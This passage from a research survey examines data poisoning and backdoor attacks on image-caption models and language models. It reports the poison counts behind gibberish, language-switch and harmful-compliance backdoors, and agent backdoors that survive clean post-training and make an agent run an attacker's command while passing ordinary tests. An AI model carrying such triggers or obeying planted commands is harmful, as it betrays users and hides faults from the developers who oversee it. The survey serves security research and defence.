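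where $F$ is the generator's feature extractor. This is feature collision again, but LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look to people, replaces the limit on each pixel. The limit $p$ is 0.07, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for exceeding it.

Shan and colleagues updated pretrained generators, including Stable Diffusion XL, with 100,000 new pictures. About 100 poisoned pictures were usually enough to corrupt a concept, and 200 gave a success rate above 84%. A picture counted as a success if a classifier did not recognise it as the requested concept, even if it did not show the attacker's intended substitute, such as a cat in place of a dog. The attack needs few pictures because it competes mainly with clean pictures of the same concept, and any one concept has relatively few of these. Only about 0.1% of the captions in a large public dataset mention dogs, for example. Corrupting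 a concept in a generator trained from scratch took a number of poisoned pictures equal to about 2% of the clean pictures related to that concept.

The matching captions also help poisoned pairs evade automatic filters. A filter set to reject 10% of clean pairs caught 89% of openly mismatched pairs but only 47% of Nightshade's. Shan and colleagues offer the tool to artists who want to deter companies from using their work without permission, so the data owner is the attacker, as with unlearnable examples. Damaging the whole model still took a large share of the data. The paper reports that a generator stopped producing meaningful pictures for any request once attackers had poisoned 250 concepts with 100 pictures each, a total of 25,000 pictures, or a fifth of the data in the update.

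Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, describe an attack whose goal is harder to see in any single picture. The attacker changes how often two features occur together without changing how common either one is. Suppose that among 100 faces, 25 have both features, 25 have neither, and 25 have each one alone. The attacker replaces some of them so that 35 have both, 35 have neither, and 15 have each one alone. Each feature still appears in 50 faces, so counting the features separately would not reveal the change. In their most extreme example, they replaced 58% of the training pictures, and the effect grew roughly in proportion to the share the attacker controlled. An outsider with a few hundred pictures on the web is therefore unlikely to achieve much this way.

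### The six questions for image-caption models

1. **Who can insert data?** Anyone whose pictures and captions the victim collects, or anyone who buys an expired domain in the dataset's list. Wikipedia editors can reach datasets that use its regular copies.

2. **How much?** Three pairs in 3 million for a targeted attack that worked 40% of the time, and 300 for a backdoor that worked half the time. The simulated attack through expired domains used 1,000 pictures per target in 400 million. Corrupting one concept in a generator took about 100 pictures.

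3. **Does the attacker control the labels?** Usually yes, because the publisher of a picture writes its caption. The buyer of an expired domain controls only the picture and has to choose among existing captions. Nightshade deliberately keeps captions that match.

4. **What does the attacker know of the model and the data?** The attacks on CLIP need suitable captions but not the victim's parameters, and the list of addresses in a web dataset is public. Nightshade needs an open generator as a surrogate. Associative poisoning assumes that the attacker knows the training data.

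5. **What counts as an unnoticeable change?** Often there is no limit on the picture, because nobody looks at it. The pair may still have to pass automatic checks for duplicates and mismatched captions. Nightshade adds a limit on visible differences, and associative poisoning keeps the frequency of each feature the same.

6. **Does the attacker need access again at test time?** Only for a backdoor with a patch. In the attacks on image search and generators, ordinary users type the affected words themselves.

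## Language models: a fixed number of poisoned documents

An image-caption model picks its answer from a list that the user supplies. A language model writes its answer, so an attacker has no fixed set of classes to move an input between. The model learns to predict each token of a text from the tokens before it, by minimising

$$-\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives it. Every token therefore serves as the label for the text before it, and anyone who writes a document that ends up in the training data also writes its labels.

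The attacker's goal is a behaviour, such as producing gibberish, switching to another language or answering a request that the model should refuse. Researchers need a separate test for each behaviour, so the success rates aren't directly comparable. The condition that activates the behaviour can also be much broader than a trigger. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studies attacks in which a whole task, such as writing verse, makes the model insert a name or sentence of the attacker's choice. The attacker adds 10 to 50 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones.

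Neural Cleanse can't find such an attack, because there is no trigger to recover. Sun and colleagues instead compare the model's answers before and after fine-tuning. They look for the tasks on which its predictions changed most, then for words that recur in the new answers but never appear in the old ones.

Training also has several stages. Pretraining uses enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web. In post-training, the developer fine-tunes the model on instructions with good answers, and often continues with comparisons between answers or rewards for completed tasks. An attacker who reaches only the pretraining data affects the released model indirectly:

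$$\theta_{\text{pre}} = \text{Train}(\mathcal{D} \cup \mathcal{D}_p), \qquad \theta_{\text{final}} = \text{PostTrain}(\theta_{\text{pre}}, \mathcal{D}_{\text{post}}).$$

The attacker's score depends on $\theta_{\text{final}}$, and therefore on post-training data $\mathcal{D}_{\text{post}}$ that the attacker did not tamper with. Post-training can change every layer of a language model, whereas the retraining on Swedish road signs left the layers with the backdoor unchanged.

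### 250 documents at four model sizes

Earlier research on pretraining assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang et al., 2024), for example, assumed 0.1%. Under this assumption, the attack gets harder as models grow, because developers train larger models on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

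Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which an earlier study had found to be the best ratio for a given amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice as much text. For each of these eight combinations of model size and amount of text, they placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data. They repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

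The poisoned documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. To measure this, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They judged the text to be noticeably degraded if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed. The minimum lies somewhere between the two, but they did not test any numbers in that range.

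The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, of which 420,000 is 0.00016%. An attacker who needed 0.1% of that data would have to supply 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length. The difference between the two assumptions grows with the model:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
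|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

Larger models also learn more from each example, so the effects of the larger model and the larger dataset might have cancelled out. The runs with half and twice the text help to rule this out. The model size was the same in both, and the attack was about as effective with four times as much clean data. The backdoor also appeared after the model had processed a similar number of poisoned documents, most clearly in the runs with 500 poisoned documents.

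These runs cover 10 to 40 tokens per parameter and models of up to 13 billion parameters. They don't establish how many poisoned documents an attack needs against a small model trained on far more text, or against the much larger models that companies now sell. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour to learn, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned documents.

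### Switching language and answering harmful requests

In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues used a backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German. To save computation, they started with a checkpoint from halfway through the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued training it on a mixture of clean and poisoned text. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had received the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often, whatever the rate.

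They also started from three points in Pythia's pretraining, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean text. A batch is the group of examples the model processes before each change to its parameters. Four entirely poisoned batches were enough for a high success rate in all three cases, although the last model had received four times as much clean text as the first.

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. For a given number of poisoned examples, the attack's success rate changed little when they raised the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's commercial service. For the German backdoor, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 training examples.

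The paper says "near-constant" because the number did rise slightly in fine-tuning. A formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to the German results is

$$\text{success rate} \approx \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}},$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ the number of poisoned examples. According to this formula, a dataset a hundred times larger, with 100,000 examples instead of 1,000, requires only about a sixth more poisoned examples for a success rate of 80%. They caution that other formulas could fit the same data. The learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step, mattered much more. When they reduced it to a sixteenth with 1,000 training examples, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90.

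In the Llama experiment, the training data always contained as many refusals of harmful requests as poisoned examples, and only the number of harmless instructions increased. The experiment therefore shows that adding unrelated data hardly weakens the attack, but it didn't test what would happen if the developer added many more refusals.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), however, tested a fine-tuning attack whose effect depended on the poisoning rate rather than the number of poisoned examples. The attack gives a model a general preference, for instance for Catholicism, without any trigger. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples had as much effect as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000, a rate of 40% in both cases.

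The two findings are compatible if an attack's success depends on what the model learns from clean data about the same situation. Each clean answer about a favourite religion, or even one in a neutral tone, may move the model back towards its ordinary preferences. Clean text rarely contains a backdoor's trigger, so the model learns little from it about how to respond to the trigger. Researchers therefore shouldn't assume that the near-constant count found for backdoors also holds for attacks that change a model's behaviour in general. In the 2021 benchmark, the poisoning rate alone did not predict success on images either.

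### Why more clean text might not dilute a trigger

Wang and colleagues' formula for image backdoors suggests part of the explanation. It implies that a trigger almost absent from the clean data works on a perfect learner even at a tiny poisoning rate. A real model still has to learn the association from a few examples.

Souly and colleagues suggest that a model must take a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data to learn the attack. The parameters change once per batch, so the gradients for all the examples in a batch are computed on the same version of the model. If an attacker's 500 poisoned documents each fall into a different batch, the model takes 500 steps that include poisoned data, each building on the earlier ones. If 50 fall into each batch, it takes only ten such steps.

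This would explain why attacks on Pythia needed more poisoned examples when more of them shared a batch. Pythia's batches contain 1,024 examples, so the four fully poisoned batches held about 4,100, many times more than the 250 documents that sufficed for gibberish. The comparison is loose because the behaviours differ. An attacker on the web can't choose the batches, but a few hundred documents scattered at random over a large dataset will nearly all fall into different batches. The number of poisoned steps then stays about the same as the dataset grows.

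A larger dataset also puts more clean training steps between poisoned documents, during which the model could forget the trigger. The experiments show that it mostly doesn't, at least at these sizes, but the hypothesis doesn't explain why. Souly and colleagues present the hypothesis as a subject for further work and did not test it separately.

Two theoretical papers from September 2026 examine trigger strength. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) calculates how strong a trigger has to be when the attacker poisons a share $\pi$ of one class. The strength $\alpha$ is the distance the trigger moves an input.

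A linear classifier learns to respond to the trigger's direction by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha$. At test time the trigger moves the input by $\alpha$ in that direction, so its effect on the answer is proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. A model that learns new features can build a detector for the trigger, and the effect then grows as $\pi\alpha^4$. To keep the effect the same as $\pi$ falls, the attacker needs

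$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2} \;\text{ for the linear model,} \qquad \alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4} \;\text{ for the model that learns features.}$$

The share of poisoned text falls by a factor of about 22 between the 600-million- and 13-billion-parameter models in the table above. To offset this, these formulas imply that the trigger would have to become 4.7 times stronger for a linear model and 2.2 times stronger for one that learns features, but Souly and colleagues used the same kind of trigger throughout. Seddik and Seddik offer their theory as a mechanism for the near-constant count. It explains why dilution matters less than a linear model would suggest, but it doesn't imply a constant count at a constant trigger strength.

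The theory also hasn't been shown to apply to language models. Seddik and Seddik checked it on synthetic data and three small image datasets, with 1% to 36% of the data poisoned. It isn't clear what trigger strength would mean for text, where a word is either present or absent.

**General damage.** Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, ask how much poison harms a model's predictions on clean text. They don't study backdoors. In their own pretraining runs, the relative increase in perplexity was approximately

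$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoning rate (not the perturbation bound) and $C$ is a constant. One would expect the exponent $a$ to be 2. The loss is flat near its lowest point, so if the poison moves the parameters by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$, the loss rises only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time.

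To explain this, Halder and colleagues solve a simplified model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. The learner cuts off extreme values to limit the influence of poison, but loses some information by doing so. With the best possible cutoff, the damage depends on how much clean data the learner has for each of the many directions it must learn:

- When **clean data are scarce**, a direction has only a few clean examples, and they can't outweigh even one poisoned example. The damage is proportional to $\varepsilon^{q/(q+2)}$, where a larger $q$ means that extreme examples are rarer.
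- When **clean data are ample**, every direction has many clean examples that dilute the poison. The damage is proportional to $\varepsilon^{2-2/q}$.

For $q = 2$ the exponents are ½ and 1. If the dataset grows a hundredfold while the number of poisoned examples stays fixed, $\varepsilon$ falls to a hundredth of its original value. The general damage then falls to a tenth if clean data remain scarce in every direction, and to a hundredth if they are ample. In both regimes, a fixed number of poisoned documents therefore does less general harm as the dataset grows.

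The scarce-data regime offers limited support for a constant number of poisoned documents. In that regime, a poisoned example keeps its full effect on the direction it hits, even though that direction becomes a smaller part of the whole. A rare trigger may well be such a direction, since almost no clean text involves it. In the ample-data regime, the attacker must add more poison as the clean data grow, much as in the experiment with general preferences. Both readings are analogies, and Halder and colleagues call the link between their simplified model and real language models a hypothesis.

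### What is left after further training

Souly and colleagues did not show that any of their backdoors survives realistic post-training. When they continued to train Pythia on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, the German backdoor slowly weakened. The rate depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier batches, but in no clear pattern.

They also simulated the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. German answers stood for the harmful behaviour, so they fine-tuned the poisoned models on German questions with English answers. This reduced the backdoor's success rate to almost zero on Pythia, and 100 such examples reduced it to below 30% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. A developer who doesn't know what behaviour the attacker planted may do worse, because the clean examples in this test corrected exactly that behaviour.

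Other evidence on whether backdoors persist was mixed. According to Souly and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues found that gibberish backdoors survived fine-tuning and preference training, while backdoors for harmful answers mostly did not. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors were more persistent in larger models, but they had planted the backdoors during fine-tuning. By contrast, *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers deactivated a backdoor of that kind in models of three sizes.

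The clearest case of persistence so far is from October 2026. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that carries out tasks on a computer by issuing commands. Post-training used only clean data and had three stages: fine-tuning on instructions, preference training, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker.

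One trigger was a rare string that the attacker has to place somewhere the agent will read it. The other was a kind of ordinary file path that users themselves might mention. For the more effective of two kinds of poison, the success rates after all three stages were:

| Parameters | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

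Hu and colleagues count a prompt as a success if the agent issues the command in at least one of 32 attempts, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. Clean models never issued the command. Post-training did little to weaken the backdoor. In the largest model, the success rate with the file path was 92.0% after the first stage of post-training and 92.7% after the last. The rate was low before post-training because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives its instructions. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a developer who ran only those tests would not notice the backdoor.

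This result refutes the view that clean post-training reliably removes what pretraining has planted. It doesn't show that a few hundred documents are enough for such a backdoor. At a rate of 0.1%, the poison amounted to about 500,000 short documents. Hu and colleagues also trained the largest model with smaller amounts, using the rare string:

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned documents | Success after post-training |
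|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500,000 | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% |

Each row is a single training run, and the 20.0% compares with an average of 10.5% over three runs, so chance plays a large part. A rate of 1.4% is about 14 of roughly 1,000 prompts, but the agent never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger. All the models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data.

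Success rose steadily with model size in these tests, and Hu and colleagues expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse for poison that had no trigger and made models favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters retained about 40% of this bias, and models with 709 million and 1.3 billion retained less than 15%. Ordinary fine-tuning probably affects a general preference more than a response to a trigger that is absent from the fine-tuning data. Neither study used models large enough to show what happens at commercial scale.

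### What "clean-label" can mean for text

The usual definition of "clean-label" assumes that each example has a separate label, which pretraining documents don't have. The closest equivalent is a document that reads like something a person might have written for an ordinary reason. The gibberish documents obviously fail this test. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting training texts with a language model, which some developers do to improve quality, removed this kind of poison.

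Fine-tuning data are more like labelled pictures, because each instruction comes with a response. Here "clean-label" could mean that a reviewer would accept every response as a good answer to its instruction. By this standard, the harmful answers in the Llama experiment and the German answers to English questions were visibly mislabelled.

A picture of a dog has one correct label, but a request for a story has countless acceptable responses. An attacker can poison the training data through the choice of responses, even if each one is fine on its own, so a reviewer who checks them one at a time would find nothing wrong. Draganov and colleagues report that, with every data filter they tried, enough of their poisoned text got through for the attack to keep working.

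The property of the text that the reviewer examines also matters. A response can be accurate, fluent and polite, and still favour a company or contain a sentence that recurs suspiciously often across the dataset. A definition of "clean-label" for text therefore has to specify both the standard for an acceptable response and whether the reviewer judges single examples or the dataset as a whole. For images, the standard was usually obvious, and most papers considered only the review of single pictures.

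### The six questions for language models

1. **Who can insert data?** For pretraining, anyone whose text a developer collects from the web. Graf and colleagues estimate that about 0.13% of attempts to add a comment to a web page would reach the training data, so 250 documents would take roughly 190,000 attempts. For fine-tuning, the likeliest source is a contractor or another supplier of examples.

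2. **How much?** For gibberish, 250 documents at every size up to 13 billion parameters. In fine-tuning, tens of examples were often enough for a backdoor. The agent backdoor that survived post-training in most tests used 0.1% of the pretraining data, and with 2,500 documents it hardly worked.

3. **Does the attacker control the labels?** Yes, because the attacker writes the whole document, or both the instruction and the response.

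4. **What does the attacker know of the model and the data?** Very little. Hu and colleagues assume no knowledge of the architecture, the clean data or the post-training. The number of poisoned examples needed does depend on the learning rate, which an outsider can't see.

5. **What counts as an unnoticeable change?** There is no agreed measure. Nobody reads most pretraining text, so the practical limit is what automatic filters remove. A reviewer of fine-tuning data might expect each response to be a good answer.

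6. **Does the attacker need access again at test time?** For a rare trigger, yes, though it may be enough to put the trigger in a text that the model will read. If the trigger is an ordinary phrase, a file path or a whole task, users supply it themselves.

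## What outsiders can reach in practice: a survey of 271 practitioners

In poisoning experiments, the attacker starts with access to part of the training data. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) asked people who work with AI in industry how often an outsider could get that access. They compared the answers with the assumptions in research papers on six kinds of attack, including poisoning and backdoors.

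The survey recruited 271 unpaid participants between April and July 2023 through social media, personal contacts and online communities for AI engineers. It excluded people who only worked with services such as ChatGPT. Each participant described one project in an anonymous questionnaire, and 201 answered every question. About half had models in production.

All participants spoke English, and about three quarters worked for companies headquartered in North America or Europe. Grosse and colleagues put the margin of error at around 6 percentage points, but that calculation assumes a random sample, and the participants were volunteers. The answers also cover only the access that participants knew about.

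### Access to data and models

The percentages in each row don't add up to 100, mostly because some participants skipped questions:

| Part of the system | Open to third parties | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |
| Model parameters | 7.7% | 75.5% |
| Queries to the model | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| Model outputs | 49.1% | 37% |

A backdoor attacker usually has to alter the training data and later present the trigger. About 13 participants (4.7%) described a system where both were possible. Even with a random sample of this size, the true share could range from about 3% to 8%. By comparison, 34.6% described a system open to black-box evasion, which needs no training data.

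The 4.7% figure is too strict for some backdoors. An attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign does not need an account with the company that runs the classifier, and ordinary users can supply the trigger if it is a film title or a file path. The figure also includes only direct access to the finished training set. A company that trains a malware detector on files from a public upload service would probably call its training data closed, even though anyone can contribute files to the service.

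Grosse and colleagues therefore asked what share of the training data came from public sources such as the internet. Among participants whose data was closed, 47.1% used no public data, but 42% took at least 1% of their data from public sources, including 17% who took more than half. These percentages fit a group of 121 people, whereas 71.6% of the sample is 194 people. The smaller group probably includes only those who answered "not accessible at all", and not those who answered "under access control".

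Security experience made no measurable difference to how open a system was. Participants with more AI experience and those with more mature projects used somewhat less public data, but the correlations were weak (about −0.2).

### How much data an attack needs

Grosse and colleagues relied on the survey by Cinà and colleagues for the assumptions made in research. Grosse had co-written that survey, which deals mostly with images. They compared the share of data altered in each paper with the share of public data that participants reported. Of the 32 papers in the third column, 10 describe targeted attacks without a trigger.

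| Share of training data | Papers on availability attacks | Papers on backdoor and targeted attacks | Participants with this share of public data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 30.3% |
| Under 10% | 0 | 12 | 20.4% |
| 10–30% | 13 | 20 | At most 10.7% |
| Over 30% | 3 | 0 | At most 30.3% |

Most papers altered 10–30% of the data, which was the least common range in practice. That range may have been least common partly because the questionnaire offered 10–15% and 25–50% as answers but nothing in between. The figures for the two upper ranges are estimates for the same reason.

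Matching the ranges also makes these attacks look less applicable than they are. An attack that needs 10% of the data works just as well on a company that takes 60% from public sources. If $a$ is the share of a system's data that the attacker can alter, the reach of an attack that needs a share $r$ is

$$\text{reach}(r) = \text{share of systems with } a \ge r.$$

This can only grow as $r$ falls, because every system open to a demanding attack is also open to a less demanding one. Adding up the answers from the participants with closed data shows how quickly it grows:

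| Share of data the attack needs | Participants with at least that much public data |
|---|---|
| 50% | 17% |
| 25% | 22% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 1% | 42% |

For the whole sample, Grosse and colleagues estimate that an attack needing 5% of the data could affect 40.6% of the systems.

All these figures are upper limits, since no attacker controls everything a company collects from the web. If a company takes a share $p$ of its data from public sources and the attacker controls a share $c$ of that, then $a = c \times p$. When half the data is public and the attacker controls 1% of that half, $a$ is only 0.5%. To raise $a$ to 10%, the attacker would have to control a fifth of the public data the company uses. The cheapest expired domains in LAION-400M accounted for only 0.01% of the dataset.

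This is a better reason than the gap in the middle to think that researchers have assumed attackers can do more than they can. But researchers may have altered a larger share of the data than their attacks needed. Gu and colleagues poisoned 10% of their digit images, but Turner and colleagues later got the same kind of backdoor to work by poisoning 0.15% of CIFAR-10. The paper counts therefore show what researchers chose to test, and many of the attacks may work with less poisoned data.

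The questionnaire also measured public data only as a share. Judging whether a system is open to an attack that needs a nearly constant number of examples, such as the gibberish backdoor in language models, also requires knowing the size of its training set. Grosse and colleagues report dataset sizes separately from public shares, so their results can't show how many systems would be open to such an attack.

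### Smaller inputs than in research

More than half of the participants worked with inputs of 10 to 1,000 features (27.2% with 10 to 100 and 25.8% with 100 to 1,000). MNIST digits, with 784 pixels, fall within this range, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Inputs on the scale of ImageNet were uncommon. Some participants (9.6%) had only 10 to 100 features but more than 100,000 training examples. Grosse and colleagues know of no thorough study of security under these conditions, although the attacks on tabular data come close.

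Clean-label image attacks depend on adding up small changes to many values. In a table with 50 features, compared with CIFAR-10's 3,072 values per image, the same bound on each value allows only about a sixtieth of the total change. A trigger that puts a conspicuous value in one column avoids this limit, but a simple range check may find it.

Domain experts may also look at the data, since 37.8% of participants worked with one, such as a doctor on a medical project. The survey does not show how often these experts check training examples.

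The survey also leaves open how secret the features were and how easily participants could judge the quality of their training data, both of which can affect whether an attack succeeds. The questionnaire asked about each on a scale from 0 to 100, but the answers clustered around the middle, and Grosse and colleagues considered them too uninformative to use. Secret features were the strongest obstacle to StingRay's attack on malware detectors, so it would be useful to know how common they are.

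### Poison in a pretrained model

An attacker who poisons a model before the victim downloads it needs no access to the victim's data. Almost half of the participants (48.1%) fine-tuned third-party models, and only 24.3% used no third-party models. Twelve of the 32 papers on backdoor and targeted attacks studied fine-tuning.

The 48.1% is again an upper limit. The survey did not cover where the models came from, and an attacker would have to either persuade victims to choose a particular model or poison the data of a provider they already trust. The backdoor would then have to persist through the victim's own training. The backdoor in the American road-sign network did only modest harm after retraining on Swedish signs, whereas the file-path backdoor in language-model agents remained after three stages of clean training.

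Public pretrained models also help an attacker who poisons only the fine-tuning data. Few participants published their finished model's parameters, but a feature collision attack needs only the public feature extractor, as long as the victim doesn't change that extractor during fine-tuning.

Attackers can also tamper with the software used for training. Nearly nine in ten participants used open-source code, and Grosse and colleagues cite attacks in which a manipulated library changes the order of the training data or the model's initial parameters. The attacker first has to get the altered library onto the victim's computer.

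### Documented incidents

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report published by NIST, describe three cases of poisoning outside the laboratory:

- In 2016, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after less than a day because it had picked up offensive statements from users.
- At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter into letting other malicious messages through.
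- Attackers uploaded similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal so that the service would misclassify that family.

All three systems kept learning from new data after their release, so the attackers could see how a system behaved before they poisoned it. Most of the experiments on images, by contrast, involve a single training run. The accounts of these attacks don't mention surrogate models or optimised perturbations. The attackers used access that any user of these services had, and those who attacked Gmail made up for crude methods by sending a very large number of messages.

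Cinà and colleagues also describe a case with false labels. Extremists tagged pictures of portable ovens on wheels as "Jewish baby strollers" to influence Google's image search. The people who supplied the pictures also supplied the descriptions, as with captions in web datasets.

An earlier survey by Grosse and co-authors also found cases of poisoning in industry. Grosse and colleagues suggest that limited access may help explain why few incidents are known. But known incidents are a poor measure of how often poisoning happens. Users noticed within hours that Tay was offensive, whereas a backdoor has no visible effect until someone presents the trigger, so a victim may never discover it.

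### NIST's categories for predictive and generative systems

The NIST report offers a common vocabulary for attacks on AI and has no legal force. It treats predictive systems, such as classifiers, separately from generative ones, which produce text, images or other content. Two Cisco employees helped write the report, and Cisco says the previous edition focused on predictive systems and covered generative ones only in a preliminary way.

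For predictive systems, Vassilev and colleagues based their classes of poisoning on the framework of Cinà and colleagues. Their index sorts each class by what the attack damages:

| Class of poisoning | Predictive systems | Generative systems |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning in general | Availability | Availability, integrity |
| Targeted poisoning | Integrity | Integrity |
| Backdoor poisoning | Integrity | Integrity, privacy |
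| Clean-label poisoning | Availability, integrity | Not listed |
| Clean-label backdoor | Integrity | Not listed |
| Model poisoning | Availability, integrity, supply chain | Supply chain |

Model poisoning means changing the model directly, for example by offering a backdoored model for download. Generative systems are also open to a fourth kind of damage, misuse, in which the attacker gets around restrictions on what the model may produce. The diagram of attacks in the report by Vassilev and colleagues lists poisoning under misuse, but the index does not. According to the report's web page, NIST announced in June 2025 that there was an error on the page where the index begins.

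The generative half keeps the targeted and backdoor classes but drops both clean-label classes. It also drops the "label limit", the predictive half's term for an attacker who can alter examples but not choose their labels. These omissions make sense for pretraining documents, which have no separate labels, but they leave no term for poisoned fine-tuning data whose responses a reviewer would accept.

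The classes it keeps don't always mean the same thing. In the predictive half, a backdoor needs a trigger and a targeted attack affects a few chosen inputs. In the generative half, Vassilev and colleagues' example of targeted poisoning is a model that gives faulty answers whenever a query contains a certain trigger phrase, which is a backdoor by the predictive definition.

They also describe backdoors as the only attacks that require control of both training and test data. That description fits an attack that uses a patch on a photograph, but not the film-review attack, in which people other than the attacker write the trigger.

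The generative half adds a capability called resource control, the power to change documents or web pages that a model reads while in use. Attacks that use it count as indirect prompt injection rather than poisoning. The predictive half lacks this capability, although tabular foundation models also read outside data when making predictions. That may be why Alparslan classed his attack on their context as targeted poisoning.

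The recommended defences also come largely from work on images. Vassilev and colleagues say that most of the backdoor defences they list were designed for image classifiers and fixed triggers, and that some failed against clean-label backdoors in malware detectors. They recommend largely the same defences for generative systems as for predictive ones.
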